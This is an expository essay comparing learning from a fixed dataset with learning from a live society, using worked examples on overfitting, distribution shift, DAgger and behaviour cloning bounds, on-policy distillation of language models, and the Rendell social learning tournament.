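# Learning from an ongoing society compared with fitting a fixed dataset

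## Three ways to learn: from a stored sample, from the world, and from others

Most AI systems that imitate people learn from a fixed dataset, a stored collection of records such as text, code, photographs, and logs of what customers clicked. Engineers adjust the system until its output resembles the records, which do not change or react to the system during this process. Children, apprentices, and young chimpanzees learn mostly from a live source, meaning people or animals who go on acting and learning while the learner watches. AI systems can also learn from a live source, either people or other AI systems.

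The idea that a live source can supply something a fixed dataset lacks draws on animal behaviour, economics, psychology and machine learning, but researchers in these fields do not all ask the same question. Biologists usually compare an animal that copies others with one that works alone. Neither animal uses a stored dataset, so if the copier does better, that does not show that live data is better than stored data.

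### Overfitting, and a town with twenty restaurants

A training sample is the set of cases that engineers use to fit a system. Generalisation is how well the system then does on cases outside the sample. The *Generalization* chapter of Dive into Deep Learning, an online textbook, illustrates the difference between fitting a sample and generalising with two students preparing for an exam. One memorises the answers to all the past papers. The other has a poor memory but picks up patterns well enough to get 90% of questions right. The memoriser easily scores higher if the exam reuses old questions, but may freeze on new ones, where the other student may still get 90%.

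The memoriser has overfitted. Overfitting means fitting accidental features of a sample, so that performance on new cases is worse than on the sample. A learner can overfit without memorising anything, just by picking the best of several options on little evidence.

Suppose a town has twenty equally good restaurants, each deserving a score of 3.0. A newcomer has one report on each. A report's score is 3.0 plus noise from the dish, the waiter and the reviewer's mood. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the reports fall between 2.0 and 4.0. The newcomer picks the restaurant with the highest score. The highest of twenty independent draws from a standard bell curve averages about 1.87, so the chosen restaurant's score will average about 4.9. New visits there will average 3.0, even though the restaurant hasn't got worse, because the newcomer chose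 it for a lucky report and that luck doesn't carry over.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, defines it in several ways. The definition that fits the newcomer is the gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true mean, which is about 1.9 points in this town. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) calls the same bias the "optimizer's curse" and links it to overfitting in machine learning. The gap grows with the number of options and shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. With four visits to each restaurant, the winner's average score would fall to about 3.9, and with twenty-five visits, to about 3.4.

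A new report is also noisy, but its noise didn't affect the choice of restaurant, so it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Averaging nine new reports with the old one, which was high by luck, gives about 3.2, while rereading the old reports gives 4.9 every time.

A cleverer reader could get somewhat more out of the stored reports. A newcomer who knew the size of the noise could notice that the twenty scores vary no more than noise alone would make them vary, and suspect that the restaurants are all alike. But one visit to each restaurant does not reveal the size of the noise. In a second town, where quality and noise each had a standard deviation of 0.71, the reports would have the same spread as the first town's, but the top-scoring restaurant would have a true quality of about 3.9. The newcomer can't tell from the stored reports which town they live in, but could find out by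 making return visits.

More independent evidence reduces overfitting, whether it comes from live data or a stored sample. With twenty-five stored reports per restaurant, most of the problem would have gone before the newcomer arrived. But a reviewer who saw the 4.9 before writing has not given a fully independent report.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the same effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round a model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. When the loop reused the same 16 questions every round, the final score on them exceeded accuracy on 600 unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions the excess was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 questions not used for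 selection removed the average bias from the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. In the one setting where Hu and Tang drew new questions every round, the better measurement did not raise the final gain.

Reused data doesn't always mislead. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, where contestants repeatedly check their entries against one held-out set and a separate set, used only once, decides the final ranking. Competition test sets tend to be far larger than 16 items, which probably explains much of the difference. A gap between training and test performance isn't always harmful either. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, the best predictive models often do far better on their training data than on new data.

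### When the town changes

So far, the restaurants have not changed. If the chef at a truly excellent one leaves, a thousand old reviews would give a very precise estimate of how good the food was before the chef left. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a learner was trained on and those it later meets. More old reviews would not help with this, though they would help against overfitting.

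Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a product recommender that works throughout winter but keeps suggesting Santa hats long after Christmas. In another of its examples, the system itself causes the shift. A lender finds that loan applicants who wear Oxford shoes tend to repay and those who wear sneakers tend to default, so it starts basing loan decisions on footwear. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords without having become more creditworthy.

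According to the textbook, learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the old situation relates to the new one. Where change is slow, engineers can keep the existing model and run a few more training steps on new data. They can also replace a fixed dataset with a newer one every month, so a fair comparison should require a live source to outperform the refreshed dataset as well as the stale one.

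### Learning alone and learning from others

Individual learning is learning by trial and error in the world, without using what others do. Social learning is learning by observing, copying or being taught by other agents, human or artificial. Neither is better in general. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI provides new insights into social learning*, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel compares meerkats, which warn one another of predators, with the yellow mongoose, a very similar animal that forages alone and relies on its own senses. Both methods seem to work equally well in the Kalahari.

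Social learning includes several processes that give the learner quite different information. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* (Gärdenfors, 2017) distinguishes imitation, in which the learner copies a sequence of actions, from emulation, in which the learner sees the result and tries to reach it by any route. Neither requires help from the animal being watched. Adolescent chimpanzees learn to crack palm nuts with stones by watching adults who rarely correct them, and can take up to four years to become proficient.

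*The cultural evolution of teaching* (Brandl, Mace and Heyes, 2023) uses a definition from the biologists Caro and Hauser: a teacher changes its behaviour only in the presence of a naive observer, at some disadvantage or at least with no immediate benefit to itself, and the observer learns more easily as a result. Explaining, reacting to mistakes and making a dangerous task safer for a beginner all count. The definition doesn't require intention, so biologists can attribute teaching to meerkats and even to some ants.

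A learner can also learn by watching what happens to others. Adélie penguins, for example, wait to see how the first one into the water fares before they follow. Morishita, Murawski and colleagues (2025) separated learning from others' outcomes from imitating their actions in *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?* Participants watched a partner choose among three options, saw whether the partner won, and then made their own choices without seeing the results. The participants' choices followed both the partner's actions and the partner's rewards. Most of the 55 people in the main study preferred a steady, successful partner to an erratic one, although an erratic partner tries more options and so reveals more about the options. In an exploratory analysis, people who preferred steady partners also relied more on imitation.

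In the restaurant town, a newcomer who joins the longest queue is imitating others. The queue shows only what people chose, not whether they enjoyed it. A newcomer who reads the scores is observing outcomes. A friend who suggests somewhere else because they know the newcomer hates fish is teaching.

### The three settings

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2023), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, draw three settings in which an artificial agent might learn.

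An agent trained on a large, static dataset can learn only the relationships that the dataset holds. One proposed example is an algorithm trained on all human knowledge from before the double-slit experiment, the demonstration with light that helped bring about quantum physics. The algorithm could not have predicted the outcome, because the outcome was a fact about nature that nobody had recorded. However, a learner could derive a new theorem from recorded axioms without any new observation.

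An agent that learns from the world produces its own data by acting and seeing what happens. This is the setting of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. In principle the data never run out, but in a small, unchanging world the agent usually settles on actions that earn reward, repeats them, and stops encountering anything new. In a large world, a complicated useful behaviour may be so unlikely to arise by accident that the agent never receives the reward that would teach it.

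When the agent interacts with the world and with others, the others change what it encounters. A routine it has settled into may stop working because a competitor has adapted to it. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue in a perspective article that this could keep supplying the agent with new data. They acknowledge, however, that multi-agent systems also typically settle into an equilibrium, and that each of the mechanisms they discuss has had only partial success by itself.

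### A text corpus is a snapshot of social learning

For language models, even the stored sample is social data, so the three settings don't form a scale from unsocial to social. Suwandschieff, Wein and colleagues (2023), in *Two-action task, testing imitative social learning in kea (Nestor notabilis)*, an experiment with parrots, quote a standard definition of social learning that includes learning from another animal "or its products", and text is a human product. Hillier, Tan and Jiang, in *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents*, work from a similar definition and describe training a language model to predict the next word of human text as arguably a form of imitation.

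The people who wrote that text had learned from others by copying recipes, sitting through lessons and correcting one another's proofs. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) describe large models as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants.

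A fixed corpus is already social, since it records what a society had worked out by the day it was collected. But it lacks later corrections and replies to questions the learner has only now thought of. Hillier and colleagues mention one symptom, models that reproduce a static view while social mores change. Real systems fall somewhere between learning from a fixed corpus and learning from an ongoing society, since companies also pay large numbers of people to rate model outputs and train on the ratings.

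### Four claims in one

"Learning from a live society works better" runs together four claims, and any of them could hold without the rest.

One reason to learn from others is that their behaviour is already selected. People mostly do the best thing they know how to do, so a learner who copies them starts from something better than a random action. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) cites an earlier computer tournament in which the strongest strategies relied heavily on copying. Selection can be weak, however. At the Schwartz Reisman Institute session with Nagel, the computer scientist Natasha Jaques remarked that "not every car on the road is a good driver". Stored behaviour has also been selected, since people publish the recipes that worked. This claim therefore favours social learning over individual learning but, taken alone, gives no reason to prefer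 a live source to a fixed dataset.

Another claimed advantage of a live source is that it is current. Researchers could test this by giving one learner the present behaviour of a group and another an older recording of the same group. If the world is stable and the group has stopped improving, the two learners should do about equally well. A live source also has a drawback, which is that a learner's earlier judgement about whom to watch may no longer be right. As Jha and colleagues note, when peers keep learning, the value of observing any one of them changes over time.

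A live source may also respond to the learner. A clean test of the effect of this compares a live teacher with a recording of the same teacher giving identical content, so that only the responses are missing. A source can easily be current without being responsive, like a live video feed of expert surgeons, or responsive without being current, like a tutor who responds to every mistake but teaches from an outdated, twenty-year-old syllabus.

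The most ambitious claim is that other agents create new problems to learn from, as when a rival finds a counter to a winning strategy. A test of this claim would compare a learner trained among agents that keep learning with one trained among frozen copies of those agents. To support the claim, the first learner would have to both face more new situations and end up better at something that matters outside the group.

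That last condition is hard to meet, because a learner can overfit a live source as well. Hillier and colleagues describe a navigation experiment by Bhoopchand and colleagues in which simple imitators did well while an expert was there to follow but failed once the expert had gone, because they had learned to follow rather than to find the way. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues likewise say that existing methods for getting groups of agents to cooperate are brittle and generalise poorly to novel situations. Researchers can check for this much as they would with a stored sample, by testing the learner with people it has never met and then alone.

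## What a fixed sample cannot supply

More old reviews would have helped the newcomer in the restaurant town, but only until a chef left. Stored data can also fall short when a learner acts on what it has learned, because its mistakes take it into situations its teacher never faced. The teacher's records don't show how to recover from those situations. Recording more of the teacher's work often doesn't help, because a good teacher still doesn't make those mistakes.

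### After the training cutoff

A language model's training text ends at a cutoff date. Without access to newer information, the model will keep naming the minister who was in office then, even after that minister is replaced. To measure how quickly a model's knowledge becomes outdated, a tester needs questions of similar difficulty from before and after the cutoff. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy on recent events could be due to harder questions.

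Developers can train the model further on newer text, but this can damage its existing skills. *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes building an assistant to answer questions about the company's internal documents. The starting model had not been trained on these documents, so its answers could only be guesses, as any such model's would be, whatever its size. Training on the documents risked weakening its ability to follow instructions, so the company mixed in ordinary chat replies. Replies sampled from the model itself preserved its chat skills better than replies from a larger model in the same family.

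How much a model forgets depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, taught small models new reasoning tasks and then retested them on seven unrelated benchmarks. With a low learning rate, the average score moved by at most 1.3 points. With a rate five times higher, it fell by 11 to 14 points. In the better set-ups, the models learned the new task about as well at the low rate. The study taught skills rather than news, but its result suggests that updating a model doesn't inevitably make it forget.

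Retrieval avoids retraining. Software searches a current collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input, so the model can read today's opening hours instead of recalling last year's. The documents stay current while the model stays fixed. This works for facts that somebody has written down, provided that the search finds them and the model relies on them over its memory. The model also has to look things up, and the question may not show that its answer has changed. Retrieval helps less with habits that show up only across thousands of small choices, such as how formally people in some profession now write to one another. It also can't return the result of an experiment that nobody has run, as in Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' double-slit example.

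### How a small error rate grows

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce a demonstrator's actions. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, engineers record an expert and fit the system to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation.

Suppose a drive lasts T steps, each bad step adds 1 to the loss, and the cloned driver picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into. If a mistake did not affect which situations came next, the driver would make Tε mistakes on average. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that is one mistake per drive.

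But a car that has drifted onto the verge faces a view that appears nowhere in the records, and its error rate there could be anything up to 100%. In the worst case, the driver gets every step wrong after its first mistake. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, and it then costs T − t + 1 steps. Adding these up over the whole drive gives

expected cost ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

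which grows with the square of T. A drive twice as long has twice as many chances to go wrong, and each wrong turn spoils about twice as much of the drive.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general bound as T²ε. For the numbers above this is 100, which guarantees nothing, since 100 steps can't include more than 100 bad ones. The driver who never recovers would average about 37 bad steps. The paper also cites a milder example, whose formula gives about 29. The same would happen to someone who tries to fill a page with one symbol by always copying the last one written, if each slip switched to a second symbol and only another slip switched back.

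Now suppose that the error rate of ε holds in the situations that the learner itself reaches, including the verge. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost of the whole run is then at most uTε. The proof compares a run in which the learner acts for some number of steps before the expert takes over with a run in which the learner acts for one more step. The two runs differ in a single choice of action, so their average costs differ by at most u times the chance of a mistake at that step. Extending the learner's part one step at a time turns the expert's run into the learner's after T steps, and adding up the differences gives the bound.

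If u is 1, the learner in the example loses one step on average, compared with 37 for the driver who never recovers. If getting back on the road takes five steps, the learner loses at most five. This advantage depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one wrong action sends the car off a cliff, u is about as large as T, and the loss can again grow with T².

### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

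To get a low error rate in the learner's own situations, engineers need to know what the expert would do there. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects this information in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task while engineers record each situation and the expert's action. They fit a first policy, a rule for choosing actions, to these records.
2. The learner performs the task with its current policy, mistakes included.
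3. The expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. Engineers add the new labels to all the earlier ones and fit a new policy to the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever policy does best in a validation test.

In early rounds the expert can take the controls part of the time, so that the dataset doesn't fill up with situations only a beginner reaches.

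The theory requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to T. It also defines ε differently for DAgger, as the error of the best single policy across all the situations that the successive learners reached. Those situations may be harder to fit than the expert's tidy runs, so an engineer who measures a 1% error on the expert's records can't assume that DAgger will also achieve 1%.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. Behaviour cloning did not improve as the human expert drove more laps. The laps were nearly all alike, and none showed how to recover. After 15 rounds, each adding a lap of about 1,000 labelled images, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off.

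In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching one. More demonstrations did not fix this. With DAgger, the player got stuck during training, the expert labeled the right action for those situations, and the player learned to get out. It covered about 2,980 units of stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300, or 3,030 when the expert took over some of the time in early rounds.

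The gain was much smaller for handwriting recognition, where the system reads a word letter by letter and uses its last guess as a clue to the next. Cloning got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger 85.5%. A wrong guess does limited harm because the system still has the image of the next letter.

### When stored demonstrations are enough

The T² bound gave researchers a reason to prefer teachers who answer questions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that behaviour cloning can often avoid the quadratic penalty. The old theorem still holds, but it takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues asked how low the error gets after n complete demonstrations, and they measured it over whole runs rather than per step.

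Suppose the learner departs from the expert at some point in only 1% of its 100-step runs. Even if each departure ruins a whole run, an average of at most one step per run is ruined. A low rate of departure measured along the expert's runs guarantees the same low rate along the learner's, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement.

For a learner that chooses among |Π| possible policies, Foster and colleagues prove that the average shortfall is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

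8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the most that a whole run can be worth. If every step can earn up to 1, R is at most T, so the shortfall grows in proportion to T and not T². They also construct a task on which no method, with or without a live teacher, can beat a constant times T/n, even though mistakes there are cheap to repair.

The upper bound holds only if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. With a more variable expert, the T² growth can return, and a live teacher does not in general prevent it. Training must also use the logarithmic loss, the standard penalty for language models, which depends on how much probability the learner gave to the expert's action. Finally, the learner must use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all modern systems do. If it has a separate policy for each step, the number of possible policies grows very quickly with T, and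 DAgger again has an advantage.

The condition most likely to fail in practice is that the learner can represent the expert's policy. The kart's steering was a weighted sum of the colours in a 25-by-19-pixel image, which probably couldn't reproduce what a human driver does. Mario's expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, but the learner received only features of the screen. DAgger's best-known successes are therefore compatible with the newer theorem.

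In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the learner the same kind of network as the expert. Imitation did not get noticeably worse with longer tasks for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. It did get worse when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also required a more complex network.

A live source can't fully correct the errors of a learner that is unable to represent its teacher. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict a sequence one item at a time. If no available model matches the source exactly, the trained model's error relative to the best available model can grow with the length of the sequence. They prove that this holds for every objective that adds up a penalty per step, including those used in online imitation methods.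 Surprisingly, the stored sequences contain enough information to avoid this growth, but extracting it takes an impractical amount of computation. They also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient method can fully remove the growth, even for a simple class of models. At least some of the error that appears to come from a lack of data is therefore due to limited computing power.

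The problem may be worse for robots, because their actions are continuous quantities such as a steering angle. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), if the learner uses only simple policies, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where small disturbances die out on their own. Where the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from stored demonstrations can rule out this exponential growth. These are worst cases, though, and the walking figure's errors did not grow even though its actions were also continuous.

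The comparison also depends on what one counts. Foster and colleagues count whole demonstrations, but an expert who answers questions can label one situation at a time. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted individual labels and took one from each of the learner's runs. Suppose a label on request costs C times as much as one from a recorded demonstration. Asking then has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u, where R is the value of a run and u is the value lost in recovering from a mistake. If R is 1,000 and u is 10, R/u is 100, so a label on request could cost many times as much as a recorded one and asking would still have the better guarantee.

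Li and Zhang tested their method on four simulated robot tasks of 1,000 steps each. It matched or beat cloning on several of them with half as many labels, though the advantage was smaller on the easier tasks. Neighbouring moments in a demonstration look much alike, which is probably why a thousand consecutive labels from one run are less informative than single labels from many different runs.

### Choosing what to ask

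DAgger's learner doesn't choose its questions, since it asks about wherever it happens to end up. Choosing them can save far more.

Suppose a newcomer wants to know how late a dinner guest can arrive before the hosts take offence, and the limit is somewhere between 0 and 60 minutes. At each party, the newcomer sees one guest arrive at a random time and whether the hosts mind. After n parties, the latest acceptable arrival and the earliest offensive one are about 120/n minutes apart on average, so narrowing the gap to a minute takes about 120 parties. The newcomer could instead ask a friend whether 30 minutes is too late, then ask about 15 or 45 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Six questions narrow it to less than a minute.

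To find the limit to within a fraction ε of the range, a learner needs a number of random examples proportional to 1/ε, or a number of questions proportional to log(1/ε). Finding it to the second would take about 7,200 parties or 12 questions.

The saving depends on honest answers and a single sharp limit. Halving the range works much less well if friends disagree or if the limit varies with the host and the occasion. A stored record of 120 parties would also have been enough to find the limit, so the questions save effort but provide no information that a large enough dataset would lack.

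Sometimes a learner needs information that no number of demonstrations contains. Foster and colleagues construct a task with one situation that would immediately reveal which of two policies the expert follows, but the expert never enters it. Stored demonstrations never include that situation, and DAgger misses it too, because a learner that imitates the expert has no reason to go there. A learner that went there on purpose and asked the expert what to do would identify the policy after a few runs. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but apprentice cooks do much the same when they ask what to do if the oven catches fire.

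### Language models marked on their own work

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. An early mistake can therefore lead it into text unlike anything it trained on, much as the kart left its track. This matters for distillation, in which engineers train a student model to match a stronger teacher model. They can train the student on stored text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text instead, and the teacher scores every token. Thinking Machines cite DAgger as an inspiration for the method.

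*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the most common version, in which the score depends only on the token the student chose. The score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.02, the score is about −3.2, and training makes the token less likely in that position. If the teacher gave it 0.8, the score is about +0.5, and training makes the token more likely.

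Thinking Machines first trained an 8-billion-parameter student on teacher-written answers to 400,000 prompts, after which the student scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. Thinking Machines estimated that reaching 70% with more teacher-written text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether one counts the computation used to write the text. They extrapolated this estimate from the earlier part of the training curve and did not run the additional training.

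*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives another widely quoted comparison. Starting from the same student, on-policy distillation reached 74.4% on the same competition in 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 hours. This shows the value of detailed marks from a strong teacher, but not that live marking beats stored text, because the comparison was with reinforcement learning.

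Piskorz and colleagues compared training on student-written and teacher-written text, with the rest of the training held fixed, and found almost no difference on the tasks they trained for. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. The choice of training objective mattered more. Forward KL divergence, which gives most weight to the tokens the teacher favours, produced 71–73% accuracy with either source. Reverse KL divergence, which gives most weight to the tokens the student favours, produced between 35% and 72%, and generally worked better on student-written text.

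Student-written text did help with harder problems. Students trained on three-number arithmetic puzzles did 10 to 15% better on four-number puzzles if they had practised on their own text. That lead did not reliably last through a later round of reinforcement learning, after which some students trained on teacher-written text scored highest.

These students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the teachers' answers in the main experiments averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, too short for errors to compound much. With mathematics solutions averaging 622 tokens, student-written text gave the best score, as the theory would predict, but Piskorz and colleagues ran each condition only once.

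In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text, and it keeps writing new text as it learns. The results above don't separate the effects of these two features. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separates them by having the student answer each problem once, before any training, and having the teacher score those answers once. The student then trains on this stored collection. Stored answers beat live ones in 14 of 17 student-teacher pairs and made training up to 11.4 times faster. For one 1.7-billion-parameter student, the final gap was 9.5 points when both methods had the same limit on answer length.

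The stored answers also beat teacher-written text on both pairs where Zhao and colleagues tried such text. So the student gained from working on its own mistakes, but a record of its initial mistakes was usually enough. A fixed dataset can supply what the teacher's text lacks if engineers build it for the particular learner.

Training on the student's fresh answers could even do harm. When student and teacher differed a lot, the student's answers grew longer during training and drifted into text that the teacher would never have written. Distribution shift then affected the teacher instead of the student, because the teacher had to mark unfamiliar work, and its marks became less useful. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports the related problem that a stronger teacher isn't always better. If its way of reasoning is too far from the student's, its scores may stop separating the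 student's right answers from the wrong ones.

Zhao and colleagues measured how similar the models were by the percentage of their 64 most likely next tokens that overlapped. Stored answers helped most when the overlap was low, around 60%. At high overlap, live answers did about as well or slightly better. For a pair with 87% overlap, switching to live answers after training on stored ones closed most of the remaining gap. Live answers also worked better when the student was a base model, one trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Its first attempts were so poor that the teacher's marks on them were of little use, so it needed marks on later, better attempts.

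## Why copied behaviour is better than average

In DAgger, an expert labels each of the learner's mistakes. Most copying needs much less help, because the copier just watches others, who may not know it is there. Copying can still beat learning alone because agents mostly perform the best behaviour they know, which improves what a learner can copy. This improvement is called filtering.

The main evidence for filtering is the computer tournament that Jha and colleagues cite, which researchers adapted for language models in 2026. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (*Why Copy Others?*, 2010) offered €10,000 for the best rule for deciding when to copy and when to learn alone, and received 104 entries, mostly from academics.

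### A hundred behaviours and three moves

The contest took place in a simulated world with 100 agents and 100 possible behaviours. Each behaviour's payoff came from an exponential distribution, which gives many small values and a few large ones. In every round, each payoff had a fixed chance of being redrawn from the same distribution. That chance was 1% in the main first-stage contests and varied widely later.

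An agent made one move per round. With Innovate, the individual-learning move, it learned the exact payoff of a random behaviour that it didn't yet know. With Observe, the social-learning move, it saw what a randomly chosen agent was doing and a noisy estimate of that agent's payoff, and it sometimes picked up the wrong behaviour. With Exploit, it performed a behaviour it knew and collected the payoff. Agents could earn only by exploiting, so they earned nothing in a round spent on either kind of learning.

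Each agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying in each round. A newborn that knew nothing replaced each agent that died, and usually inherited its parent's strategy. Agents with a higher average payoff over their lives were more likely to become parents, so strategies that earned more tended to spread. A strategy's score was its average share of the population in the last quarter of a 10,000-round run. The entries first competed in pairs, and then the ten best competed all at once.

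### The best of five

Suppose the average payoff is 1. A random behaviour is then worth 1 on average. An agent that knows two behaviours and uses the better one earns 1.5, and one that uses the best of five earns about 2.28. In general, the best of n behaviours averages

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

The formula follows from an unusual property of the exponential distribution. If a payoff exceeds some level, the excess averages 1, however high the level. The lower of two payoffs averages 1/2, and the higher one exceeds it by 1 on average, so the higher payoff averages 1.5.

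So a copier who watches someone using the best of five behaviours gets something worth 2.28 in a single move. It would need five Innovate moves, a tenth of an average life, to do as well alone. The copier doesn't have to pick a clever agent to watch, or even see what the behaviour earns.

The advantage of copying is larger for an agent that already has a fairly good behaviour. If its best behaviour has a payoff of 2, a random new one has a 14% chance of being better. The best of another agent's five behaviours has a 52% chance, provided the other agent found its five independently.

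The newcomer in the restaurant town also chose the restaurant with the best reports out of many, but gained nothing because the restaurants were equally good and only the reports differed. Filtering works only if the options differ in quality and agents find out how good they are. In the tournament, performing a behaviour revealed its true payoff, so an agent that had adopted a bad one after a misleading observation could drop it.

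A higher average payoff doesn't always make copying the better choice. Carr (2012), in *Generation and Analysis of Strategies in an Evolutionary Social Learning Game*, calculated near-optimal strategies for a small version of the tournament. In one comparison, observed behaviours had an average payoff of 110 and innovated ones 100. When the standard deviation was 10 for observed payoffs and 300 for innovated ones, the near-optimal strategy innovated 99.5% of the time. An agent can keep the best behaviour it finds and ignore the rest, so a few very large payoffs can matter more than a slightly better average.

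### The copiers win

Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap's strategy, discountmachine, won. Like the runner-up, intergeneration, it learned almost entirely by observing. Across all the entries, strategies that used Observe for a larger share of their learning moves tended to score higher, though those that spent more time learning overall tended to score lower. The best strategies learned in short bursts when payoffs fell and otherwise used behaviours they already knew.

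Rendell and colleagues then rewrote discountmachine so that it could learn only by innovating. This version came last against the same finalists. In a direct contest with the original, it couldn't establish itself until each payoff's chance of changing in every round reached 50%.

The organisers had not expected copying to do so well. In the first phase, 53% of Observe moves taught the agent no new behaviour, mostly because it already knew the one it saw. An Innovate move always taught a new behaviour and took no longer. Copying still did better, even in runs where observers got no useful information about payoffs.

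To check that filtering was the reason, Rendell and colleagues changed the simulation so that copiers could no longer benefit from others choosing to perform their own best behaviour. Social learning then did poorly. This is much better evidence for filtering than the winners' reliance on Observe, which could have had another explanation.

No strategy in the tournament learned from a fixed dataset, so these results support copying only over working alone.

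### What happens when everyone copies

Rendell and colleagues ran each finalist alone, with all 100 agents using the same strategy, and found a strong tendency for strategies that placed higher in the tournament to produce lower average payoffs. Strategies that mixed observing with innovating produced higher average payoffs, but strategies that only observed could invade these populations, because they used what the innovators had found without spending time on innovation. The invasion left the average payoff lower. Rogers' paradox, a result from 1988, also concerns copying that spreads without raising average payoffs.

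A population of pure copiers gained new behaviour only by mistake, when an agent tried to copy one behaviour and picked up another. Without copying errors, strategies that relied only on observing could not keep payoffs high on their own. Discountmachine still won the mixed contest because its rivals supplied the innovations. In a follow-up analysis, *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011) found that a population's knowledge collapsed almost to nothing when there was no innovation and there were no copying errors.

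Carr designed a strategy, relaxedlookahead, that estimated the value of each move and sometimes innovated. It beat discountmachine in 96% of games when each payoff had a 0.1% chance of changing per round, but the two were about even at 5%. In a slowly changing world, nearly all of discountmachine's agents would settle on the same excellent behaviour. When that behaviour's payoff changed, the agents knew few other behaviours and had no way to find more. But Carr's version of the game had no copying errors, which removed the accidental innovation that pure copiers depend on, so the original discountmachine would probably have coped somewhat better.

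*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016) found a similar trade-off in a model of group problem solving. Groups whose members copied the best performer did best at first, but then got stuck on a solution that individual exploration could no longer improve.

A second tournament, with 51 entries, added a fourth move, Refine, which improved a behaviour that the agent already knew. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) reports that more copying again predicted a higher score. Refining was generally not worthwhile, because the agent gave up rounds of scoring to make an improvement that any other agent could then copy. The top four entries did refine, but only under restricted conditions.

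A copier could choose its moves less carefully when others had already refined the available behaviours more. Miu and colleagues tested an agent that observed once and then repeated what it saw for life. It lost where behaviours had been refined only a little, but where they were highly refined it could invade a population of sophisticated strategies, because almost anything it might see was good. The payoffs in this tournament were also more unequal, because the organisers squared the exponential draws. The best of five behaviours was worth about 3.3 times the average, compared with 2.28 times without squaring.

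### How copied information ages

A behaviour that was excellent when the copier saw it may since have become ordinary. Discountmachine and intergeneration both allowed for this with a formula, which Fogarty, Rendell and Laland (2012), in *Mental time travel, memory and the social learning strategies tournament*, explain. The expected payoff of a known behaviour is

w(1 − p)^i + m(1 − (1 − p)^i),

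where w is the payoff in the agent's memory, i is the number of rounds since it learned that payoff, p is its estimate of the chance that a payoff changes in any one round, and m is its estimate of the average payoff of all behaviours.

The term (1 − p)^i is the chance that the payoff has not changed in i rounds. If it hasn't changed, the behaviour is still worth w; otherwise the new payoff is a fresh draw, worth m on average. Suppose a behaviour paid 10 when the agent learned it, the average payoff is 2, and 5% of payoffs change each round. After 10 rounds the chance of no change is about 60%, and the behaviour is worth about 6.8. After 50 rounds it is worth about 2.6, hardly more than the 2 expected from a random behaviour.

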